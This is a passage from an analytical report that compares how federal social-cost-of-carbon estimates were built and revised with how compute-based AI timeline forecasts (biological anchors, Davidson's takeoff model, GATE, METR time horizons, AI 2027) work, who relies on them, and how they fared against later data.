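The EPA adopted much the same approach. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) accompanied a rule on methane from oil and gas production. It combined GIVE's population, growth and emissions projections with FaIR and the new discounting method, then calculated damage in three ways:

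- **GIVE's** four sectors, country by country.
- **DSCIM**, the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group, built it from estimates for areas about the size of US counties.
- **Howard and Sterner's** 2017 curve, fitted to earlier damage studies.

For a ton emitted in 2020, the average of the three was $120 at a starting discount rate of 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. The EPA treated $190 as its central value. It chose the version from Howard and Sterner's paper that gave the lowest SCC, and it did not add 25 percent for missing damage.

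So the EPA again gave three estimates equal weight, as the IWG had in 2010. It argued that the three were independent because the studies behind GIVE and DSCIM are not in Howard and Sterner's sample. GIVE and DSCIM share only a model of coastal damage. In Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, GIVE's developers agreed that the three were "largely independent", though they had an interest in the EPA using their model.

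The three estimates have a better claim to independence than the IWG's did in 2010, but only in the damage module. They all use the same growth forecasts, temperatures and discounting, so if growth is much slower than the experts expected, all three will be wrong. Howard and Sterner's sample also includes some of Nordhaus's estimates, so the older damage literature still has some influence on a third of the average.

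The totals agree very closely, at $190, $190 and $200 for 2020. The parts behind them do not. The EPA gave this breakdown for a ton emitted in 2030, at the 2 percent rate:

| | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and other health effects | $179 | $104 |
| Farming | $4 | $103 |
| Labor productivity | $47 | Not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total | $233 | $219 |

The DSCIM parts add up to $229, slightly less than the EPA's total. The two models' farming estimates differ by a factor of more than 25. Swapping these estimates would raise DSCIM's total to over $330 and lower GIVE's to about $120, so the close agreement between the totals is partly luck.

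The EPA's values for methane support this. Using the same three damage estimates, year and discount rate, the agency valued a ton of methane emitted in 2020 at $850 with DSCIM, $1,900 with GIVE and $2,200 with Howard and Sterner's curve. Methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, so most of its warming comes in the next few decades, when DSCIM projects relatively little damage. DSCIM's damage rises steeply above 4°C, which raises its carbon dioxide value close to the other two.

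The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argued that DSCIM was not robust and could even give a negative SCC under assumptions Heritage considered more reasonable. Without DSCIM, the EPA's average for 2020 would have been about $195 instead of $190, so an objection to one of the three has little effect on the central value unless it also applies to the others.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Lesser attributes the jump in the official values to lower discount rates and to forecasts that run for three centuries instead of one. He is right about the discount rates, but the longer forecasts can't explain the increase because the IWG had been running its models to 2300 since 2010.

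### What happens when the discount rates match

Nordhaus updated his own model at about the same time. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) introduced DICE-2023, which gives an SCC of $66 under current climate policies and $50 if every country cuts emissions by the model's optimal amount. These figures seem at first to contradict those from GIVE and the EPA.

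Most of the gap comes from discounting. Barrage and Nordhaus start from the same 2 percent return on safe assets. They add half of the extra 5 percentage points they assume risky investments pay, because they judge that the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall partly with the economy. Their starting rate is therefore 4.5 percent. They concede that the evidence for using half is thin. When they ran DICE-2023 at a constant 2 percent, the SCC was $176.

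The table compares the old and new calculations for a ton emitted in 2020. The DICE-2023 figures are in 2019 dollars and the others are in 2020 dollars. The discount rates are constant for the IWG and DICE-2023 figures and are starting rates for the others.

| | 3 percent | 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| IWG's method, with the old models | $51 | $121 |
| GIVE with DICE-2016R's damage function | $59 | $152 |
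| GIVE | $80 | $185 |
| DICE-2023 | $87 | $176 |
| EPA's average | Not calculated | $190 |

Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent multiplies the SCC by 2.0 to 2.6, whichever model is used. Replacing everything else, from the growth forecasts to the damage functions, multiplies the IWG's value by 1.5 to 1.7. By the standards of this newer work, both the discount rate and the other inputs made the old federal values too low, but the discount rate, which officials had chosen, accounted for more of the gap.

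A recalculation of DICE-2016R by Smith and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced its climate equations with FaIR and found that, at a discount rate of about 3.1 percent, climate uncertainty produced SCC values from $15 to $44, a factor of about three. Lowering the rate to 1.4 percent raised the central value from $26 to $439. They chose the lower rate to produce a path that met the Paris climate targets and did not defend it on economic grounds, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the model is to the discount rate.

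Barrage and Nordhaus conclude that recent estimates agree closely once the discount rates match. The figures support this conclusion, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because DICE-2023 and GIVE share more than their predecessors did. DICE-2023 now uses a version of FaIR, and some of its growth forecasts come from the same research as GIVE's.

Damage also remains very uncertain within DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1 percent. Of this, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points and half a point from their own judgment about what is missing. The total is about one and a half times the loss in DICE-2016R, although they describe the new coefficient as almost twice the old one. When they replaced their estimate with a 9 percent loss, based on Howard and Sterner's work, the SCC rose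 from $50 to $124.

The 2023 version addresses objections from some of Nordhaus's critics. For years he had defended a smooth damage curve without tipping points, but tipping points now account for almost a third of his damage estimate.

### New estimates can settle in too quickly

Newer estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* that used four decades of data from about 1,600 regions. They projected that climate change would reduce world output by 62 percent by 2100, a far larger loss than any version of DICE projected.

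The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study to update the climate scenarios it provides to its members. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, critics cast doubt on the paper just after this update. So banks and regulators could have been testing their exposure to climate risk against a single new damage estimate.

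Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, report that data from Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999 had skewed the study's results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent. *Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, and the researchers released a revised analysis the same month. The journal decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December.

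In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) said the researchers broadly agreed with the criticisms but stood by their main conclusions, including that climate damage outweighs the cost of ambitious emission cuts. They plan to submit a new version. The error shows how much a result from 1,600 regions could depend on five years of data from one country. A loss of 23 percent would still be very large, though, so the error doesn't show that damage is small.

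The retraction came 20 months after publication. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complains that *Nature* had known of serious flaws for more than 18 of those months. Twenty months is slow for a journal, but the federal government took much longer to change its damage estimates. The central banks' network had adopted the result in less time than the journal took to retract it. The EPA's method offered more protection against a bad estimate, because any one estimate would have had only a third of the weight.

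In another 2024 paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the SCC at more than $1,000 per ton. They looked at what happened to the world economy after unusually warm years for the whole planet, whereas most researchers compare hot and cool years within each country. They estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world GDP by about 12 percent. They argue that global heat brings more storms, droughts and other extremes than local heat does, so country-by-country studies leave out much of the harm.

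The argument is plausible, but the evidence is hard to check. There is only one global temperature record, and it contains few large swings. An oil shock or financial crisis that happened to follow a warm year could distort the result, and comparing countries can't remove the distortion because every country had the same global temperature. Bilal and Känzig also had to infer the effect of permanent warming from short-lived variations. An agency could reasonably treat their figure as a sign that the upper tail of damage is longer than in GIVE's range, but it would repeat the central banks' mistake if it adopted $1,000 as its central value.

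The most recent revisions are smaller and go in both directions. In September 2026, Frances Moore and colleagues published a study of heat and work in *Nature Climate Change*. It found that lost labor productivity added $41 to the SCC for 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $1 to $108 (Nordqvist 2026, *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*). It also cut the estimate for farming from $95 to $29, so the total fell from $204 to $179.

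Moore was also the lead author of the 2017 study behind GIVE's farming estimate, so she has now sharply lowered a number from her own earlier work. The changes bring the results closer to DSCIM's, which already had a small farming loss and a $47 labor loss. If one of the EPA's three estimates fell by $25, the average would drop by only about $8. But the farming revision alone removes almost a third of the original $204, which suggests that the estimate for one sector can be badly wrong even when the total looks stable.

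Other researchers are still finding gaps. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper dated 22 November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner account for some seasons warming faster than others. This increases their projected mid-century loss of economic growth by about 16 percent.

### Criticism and response, by date

Whether the old assumptions went "unchallenged too long" depends on when the criticisms appeared and when officials acted on them. The last column shows the delay in correction, measured from the criticism or the first full federal estimate in 2010, whichever came later, because the government could not correct a method it had not yet adopted.

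| Criticism | Early example | Official response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount rate is too high for distant damage | Cline, 1992 | The IWG included 2.5 percent in 2010; OMB and the EPA adopted 2 percent in 2023 | 13 |
| The rate should fall over time | Weitzman, 1998 | OMB and the EPA adopted declining rates in 2023 | 13 |
| Best guesses hide the risk of severe damage | Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999 | The IWG published a 95th-percentile value in 2010; the EPA put a price on risk in 2023 but left out most tipping points | 0, but incomplete |
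| The damage estimates have a weak basis | The IWG itself, 2010 | The IWG used the modelers' updates in 2013; the EPA replaced the damage functions in 2023 | 3 for updates, 13 for replacement |
| Five scenarios are too few | Kopp and Mignone, 2012 | The EPA used thousands of projections in 2023 | 11 |
| Damage abroad should not count | Business groups, by 2016 | The government counted only domestic damage from 2017 and returned to global damage in 2021 | 1 |
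| The temperature equations respond too slowly | National Academies, 2016 | The EPA switched to FaIR in 2023 | 7 |
| PAGE lacks documentation and depends on the other models | National Academies, 2017 | The EPA stopped using PAGE in 2023 | 6 |

Every criticism in the table was in print years before 2023, so "unchallenged" is wrong. Several came from the government's own reviewers or from the IWG, and there were plenty of others. *Quantifying the economic risks of climate change* cites a 2013 paper in which Stern said the models grossly underestimated risk, as well as articles in *Nature* (2014) and *Science* (2016) that called for better models. But most of the criticism had little effect on the official number for a decade or more. The quickest complete response in the table, on damage abroad, followed a change of president and owed little to new evidence.

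The delay was partly political, because the IWG did not exist from March 2017 to January 2021, nearly four of the seven years between the National Academies' final report and the EPA's new values. The delay was also partly scientific, because important pieces of GIVE, including the mortality function and the emissions projections, date from 2021 or 2022. Officials who wanted to replace the damage functions in 2014 would have had little to use instead except a curve fitted to older estimates, like the one Nordhaus based on Tol's survey.

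Neither explanation works as well for the discount rate, because changing it required no new model. The IWG's 3 percent was a fair reading of bond returns in 2010, but it became harder to defend every year as those returns fell. In January 2017 the president's Council of Economic Advisers published a brief on the merits of updating the rate. Anyone with the old models could rerun them at 2 percent, as New York's environmental agency did in 2020. In 2021 the re-established IWG kept 3 percent as the central rate for its interim values, while encouraging agencies to consider lower rates. The discount rate was the easiest assumption to change and the one that mattered most, but it stayed at 3 percent until 2023.

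### The case for moving slowly

Defenders of the old method can argue that an official number should not change with every new paper. Companies plan around regulations for decades, and a rule has to survive in court. The IWG relied on published models and disclosed their limits, and the court upheld the use of its values in *Zero Zone*. An agency that adopted the Kotz estimate in 2024 would have been defending a rule based on a retracted paper by the end of 2025.

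The GAO audit, the public comments and the National Academies' reports also produced a detailed list of faults and a plan for fixing them, and the EPA carried out most of the short-term recommendations. Outside reviewers finished examining the EPA's draft in May 2023 and called it a much-needed improvement. The draft had been open to public comment since December 2022. The committee's 2016 advice to wait for a proper rebuild was sensible, because adjusting one parameter in DICE, FUND and PAGE would have left most of their problems in place.

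This argument is a good defense of caution about damage functions, since the Kotz retraction shows the danger of haste and the farming revision shows how unsettled the evidence is. It is weaker as a defense of a fixed discount rate, because OMB could have committed in 2003 to recalculating the rate from bond returns every few years, as it finally did in 2023. That rule would have been as predictable for companies and courts as a fixed 3 percent.

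Keeping the SCC stable also protected it less than its defenders hoped. The old values survived a court challenge, but a president withdrew them seven months later. The EPA's values went through a far more thorough review, yet they guided federal rules for little more than a year before the 2025 withdrawal.

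## Compute-based AI forecasts: how they work, what they share and who uses them

AI forecasters have no official number to correct, but several of their best-known models are built much like DICE. They use a short chain of equations to turn a few uncertain inputs into one headline figure, though theirs is a date rather than a price.

### The basic calculation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step on a computer, and researchers measure the computing power that goes into training an AI system by counting these steps. A compute-based forecast compares the amount that would be enough for human-level AI with the amount developers can use now. Both numbers are enormous, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

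years to wait = (log₁₀ of compute required − log₁₀ of compute available) / orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose human-level AI requires 10^34 FLOP and the largest training run today uses 10^24, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If available compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (slightly more than tripling), closing the gap takes 20 years. If it grows by a full order of magnitude a year, closing the gap takes ten. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls working out the number of years "a matter of simple division".

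Raw operations are not quite the right unit, because better algorithms get the same performance from fewer of them. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, breaks into three factors:

effective compute = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their yearly gains in orders of magnitude simply add up.

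The forecast date is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the requirement. In the slower example, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by four years, while getting the growth rate wrong by a factor of two moves it by ten or twenty. The growth rate's role is somewhat like that of the discount rate in the SCC. It compounds over the whole period, so a modest change in it can outweigh careful work on everything else.

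The approach also assumes that some amount of compute would be enough to reach human-level AI with roughly today's methods. If reaching it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the gap may not be measurable in orders of magnitude of compute.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Most of these models derive from a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander writes that the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She specifically forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", software with an impact as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth.

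The roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared computers with brains in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's contribution was to set out several rival comparisons, give each a probability and add a forecast of what developers could afford.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. For most of her hypotheses she uses this formula:

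training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. Her central estimate for F is about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a system of that size needs. She puts α at roughly 0.8, so a system with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

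H, the effective horizon length, is how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It might be a second for guessing the next word in a sentence and years for learning to run a long project. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. H multiplies the whole result, so changing it from one second to one year increases the result by a factor of more than 30 million.

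Her six hypotheses, which she called anchors, follow. The weights are from her report and the typical sizes from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI. (The summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.)

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Typical size, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5 percent |
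| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, H of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20 percent |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10 percent |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, H of about an hour to some days | 3 × 10^34 | 30 percent |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, H of weeks to years | 10^37 | 15 percent |
| Evolution | All computing by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10 percent |
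| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10 percent |

The evolution anchor has attracted the most ridicule. Cotra assumed for it that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. But the strange anchors affect the forecast less than one would expect. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35 percent of the weight and the medium horizon adds another 30, so the middle of the combined distribution falls close to the medium-horizon estimate. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the result.

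Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgments, and writes that someone could defend giving "none of these" 25 percent instead of her 10. She also lowered the probability that a small amount of compute would be enough, reasoning that companies would already have built such a system if so little were enough. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability before she weighted it. Nordhaus's early damage estimate rested on the same kind of informed guess, though it was a single figure, while Cotra's distribution spans well over ten orders of magnitude.

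To estimate when training would become affordable, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Together, these trends increase the effective computing power of the largest run by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its cap, and by less after that. Her rate for algorithms relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and it turned out to be the most damaging weakness in the forecast.

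Epoch AI gives the results as an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. Her forecast varied widely with its settings. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her estimates for 2036 as 2 percent (conservative), 18 percent (best guess) and 45 percent (aggressive).

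When Cotra released the work, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said many of the inputs were uncertain. She asked people not to circulate the key charts widely because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The work became the standard starting point even though it was never an official forecast.

### When AI speeds up its own research

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the pace of research until the transformative system arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed this assumption in 2023. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it.

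Davidson treats this as a distance divided by a speed. His best guess at the distance is four orders of magnitude of effective compute, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He then builds up the speed in stages:

| Version | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with human investment only | 8 |
| More careful treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
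| AI also automates research and other work | 5 |
| Median after varying all the inputs at random | 3 |

The third version includes the feedback. As AI takes over more tasks in software and chip research, both improve faster, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks. Davidson took the equations from growth economics, along with the standard assumption that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow the process. How much they slow it matters a lot, because if a few such tasks can stall a whole research project, most of the acceleration comes only at the end.

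Davidson used the same distribution for the compute requirement as Cotra, but his median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for hers. (Epoch AI gives her median as 2052.) He attributes the difference to a higher maximum spend on the largest training run, the feedback from automation, and the possibility of using huge amounts of compute to run an AI system after training it.

### An integrated assessment model without damages

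Epoch AI published its own model, *GATE*, in March 2025 and called it an integrated assessment model, the term climate economists use for DICE. It has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. *GATE* credits Cotra for the link from compute to automation and sets the compute required for automation much as she did. With its median settings, human-level AI arrives in about 2034.

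Like DICE, GATE combines an economic growth model with a simplified account of a technical process, so a user can change one part and see the effect on the rest. Both build on Ramsey's 1928 work on saving. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and invest to maximize the present value of consumption. A planner who discounts the future more heavily would build fewer data centers, so the discount rate affects both when advanced AI arrives in the model and what its benefits are worth today.

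GATE has no counterpart to a damage function, because none of its modules subtracts losses from accidents, misuse or loss of control. Its optional market failure is also the opposite of the one in climate economics. GATE's developers may do too little research because other people share the benefit, whereas polluters emit too much carbon because other people bear the harm. Someone who uses GATE to study the best pace of AI development will therefore learn about the drawbacks of going too slowly and very little about those of going too fast. That is a reasonable limit for a model of growth and automation, but the phrase "integrated assessment" could easily lead readers to think that someone has weighed the harms.

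*GATE* lists other simplifications, including that its model omits the supply of data and represents all algorithmic progress in one dimension. The model also omits productivity growth unrelated to AI.

### METR's measure takes over from the brain

By 2025 forecasters had another way to judge how far AI had to go. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each AI system it fitted a curve of this form:

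chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and that the best system then available had reached about an hour. (Cotra's "horizon" is a different quantity, which concerns how a system learns and not how long its tasks take people.)

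Going from one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That would take a little over four years at seven months per doubling, or about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used this trend for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. One of its two main forecasting methods extended METR's trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The other started from a separate METR test of AI research tasks and estimated how long it would take to overcome the remaining obstacles. With median settings, the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028.

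The group's AI Futures Model, from December 2025, is closer to the older models than one might expect from its use of METR. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, so the horizon grows more slowly if growth in the supply of chips or money slows, and faster if AI speeds up research. The modelers also allow each doubling to be easier than the last, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In most of its simulations, better software accounts for more of the progress than additional computing power does.

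| Model | What it dates | How it sets the requirement | Does AI speed up research? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Biological anchors | No | 2052 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Automation of all cognitive tasks | Cotra's distribution | Yes | 2043 |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Human-level AI | Cotra's method | Yes | 2034 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | METR's tests | Yes | 2027–2028 |
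| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | METR's time horizon | Yes | Early 2030s |

The medians refer to different milestones, so the table doesn't show a single estimate moving steadily closer. An AI system that can do all of a laboratory's coding might arrive years before one that transforms the economy.

METR's measure is better evidence than the brain, because researchers can keep testing new systems against it. But the AI Futures Project's calculation still depends on a guess about what time horizon on a set of test tasks corresponds to replacing a laboratory's programmers, and the test tasks are tidier than real jobs. Cotra's forecast depended on a similar guess about how a brain compares with a neural network.

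### The same people, money and data

The people behind these models overlap considerably. According to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, the organization programmed Davidson's model and ran its simulations. It published GATE two years later. Kokotajlo wrote most of the section on the framework in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's draft. Davidson also thanks Cotra and Eli Lifland for comments, and Lifland later worked on both of the AI Futures Project's models.

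Dario Amodei, who went on to run the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were technical advisors on Cotra's report, though she writes that the conclusions are her own. Christiano also commented on Davidson's report. A 2016 Open Philanthropy post, which a commenter quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, had already named Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisors its author had talked to most about AI. The author called them close friends and warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

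Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Davidson and has been a major funder of Epoch AI. The shared data may matter more than the money. Forecasters usually take growth rates from Epoch AI's records of training compute, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, while both of the AI Futures Project's models rely on METR's tests. If Epoch AI measured algorithmic progress badly, the mistake could affect several forecasts at once, just as Stanford's growth scenarios affected DICE, FUND and PAGE.

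Cotra's and Davidson's models use the same distribution for the compute requirement, so they count as one estimate of it and, by the formula for correlated errors, running both adds no evidence about it. GATE adds a little, and the AI Futures Model adds more because it starts from a different kind of observation. All of these models' estimates of growth in effective compute are closely related.

Some users of these forecasts have wanted them to share a framework. One admiring reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* compared Cotra's framework with the models climate scientists use and argued that everyone's forecast should be a variation on hers, rather than an average of her method and others. A shared framework makes disagreements easy to locate, because two people can see that they differ about, say, horizon length. But it gives up the main protection that averaging offers, because any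 fault in the framework affects every forecast and the shared error looks like agreement.

The overlap does not show that the modelers copied conclusions or that their funder wanted a particular date. Davidson's acknowledgments also include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject much of this approach, so a name on the list shows only that someone read a draft. Open Philanthropy also published forecasts that contradicted one another, which a funder enforcing a house view would be unlikely to do. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Cotra's roughly 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 with about 20 percent in another of the foundation's reports, whose estimate was based on how long other ambitious research goals had taken.

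Outsiders can also check these models more easily than they could check PAGE. Cotra released her code and spreadsheets, and the later groups put versions online where anyone can change the inputs.

### Who has relied on the forecasts

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the first two forecasts, is the best-documented user. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method was the biggest input to his timelines apart from trust in other people's views. He also explained the method to general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. His published probabilities also drew on other reports and a survey of AI researchers.

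Whether the forecast steered grants is disputed. Yudkowsky, whose research institute had sought money from Open Philanthropy, believes it did, and in December 2025 he asked for evidence to the contrary in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalls the foundation's staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the outlook that would decide his institute's chances of funding. He argues that a median date 30 years away, backed by most of the money in the field, crowded out more urgent views.

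Several people who knew the foundation well disagreed in the same discussion. One accepted that "~30 year median timelines" fairly described the foundation's position in 2020, but thought it had made little difference to grants for technical research, since funders gave extra weight to scenarios in which they had less time. The person who oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 wrote that a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had been plenty to justify urgent action. He had spent much of his time asking what to fund if only three, five or ten years remained.

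These are recollections by people on both sides with reputations at stake, so a written statement from before the report is better evidence. In 2016, four years before Cotra's report, the foundation said it gave AI such high priority partly because it saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. So the probability that mattered most to its strategy came before the model. Yudkowsky's account could still be right about particular grants, and about what applicants thought they had to say to get one.

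Other researchers have used the models. The Forecasting Research Institute put its own forecasters' inputs into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, hosted a talk in March 2023 that is recorded in *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that Cotra's results had already informed work on AI governance, but described the evidence for this as anecdotal.

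There is more evidence that laboratories share the forecasters' vocabulary than that they rely on a forecast date. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new safety tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. This rule used the forecasters' unit but didn't depend on any forecast. Laboratories also know their own spending plans and unreleased results, so they need an outside model less than a foundation does.

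*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience than its predecessors. The *New York Times* covered it, and Vice President JD Vance told the newspaper's columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Most of that audience read the story but not the model behind it. It may well have changed how some officials think, but nobody has traced a specific government decision to the dates it forecast.

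Agencies put the official SCC straight into their analysis of rules, and updates to the models could change that value, as in 2013. But no government calculation changed when Davidson's median came out ten years earlier than Cotra's. People who use an AI forecast have to decide each time how much to believe it, and even the forecasters do this. Lifland set his own median about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Model's output, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

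That freedom makes the influence of AI forecasts harder to abuse and harder to audit. An analyst could rerun the cost-benefit analysis of a fuel-economy rule with a different SCC to see whether the rule still passed, but nobody can check in the same way how a different median forecast would have changed a grantmaker's decision.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some numbers about AI training compute do bind companies. They appear in laws that single out the largest models for extra duties:

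| Rule | Threshold | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government, including safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | In force |
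| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information, with more duties for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | In force |

These thresholds do not come from the forecasting models. The European Commission explained 10^25 as a level that captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The executive order did not explain how it arrived at 10^26, which is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, the largest known training run at the time. The order's figure was meant as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined something better. California's law then copied the number and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

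A threshold of 10^26 is also far too small for lawmakers to have taken it from Cotra's requirement. It is a hundredth of her lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six, and about 300 million times smaller than her medium-horizon estimate. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, but even if algorithms had become a thousand times more efficient since then, the medium-horizon estimate would still be about 300,000 times the threshold. Lawmakers were trying to identify the next generation of models, while Cotra was estimating the compute needed to transform the economy.

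The laws and the forecasts both assume that training compute is a usable proxy for what a model can do. They also share a few people, including Lennart Heim, who co-wrote an early study of training compute with Epoch AI's founders and was among the researchers who argued for compute thresholds. The forecasters and their colleagues may therefore have helped make compute the natural thing to regulate, although the thresholds in the laws did not come from their models.

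Legislators have treated compute as a proxy more cautiously than the IWG treated its damage functions. Under the AI Act, a company can argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller one that does. The thresholds count physical operations, not effective compute, so better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model while staying below them. The act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. To do so, it will need an estimate of algorithmic progress, and much of the available evidence comes from Epoch AI.

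## AI forecasts checked against events and outside review

The early AI forecasts were most wrong about algorithmic progress, which European regulators will also have to estimate. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with the growth Epoch AI had measured since 2020. A year later, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

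### How one input moved the date

GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, used about 10^23 FLOP in training. Alexander puts the distance from there to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that distance by the yearly growth gives two very different dates:

| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to gain twelve | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
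| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

The requirement is the same in both rows, so the ten-year difference comes entirely from growth.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 may be a slip, because he gives the same number for the measured growth in physical compute. Crox put growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, which matches the trends in Cotra's report. At that rate, gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years and gives a date of 2050, close to Cotra's median of 2052. The original error was therefore probably larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

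Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200 percent, a tripling. This difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in growth if the old rate was 3.6-fold, and a little over half if it was 2.5-fold. Physical compute also grew faster than they expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

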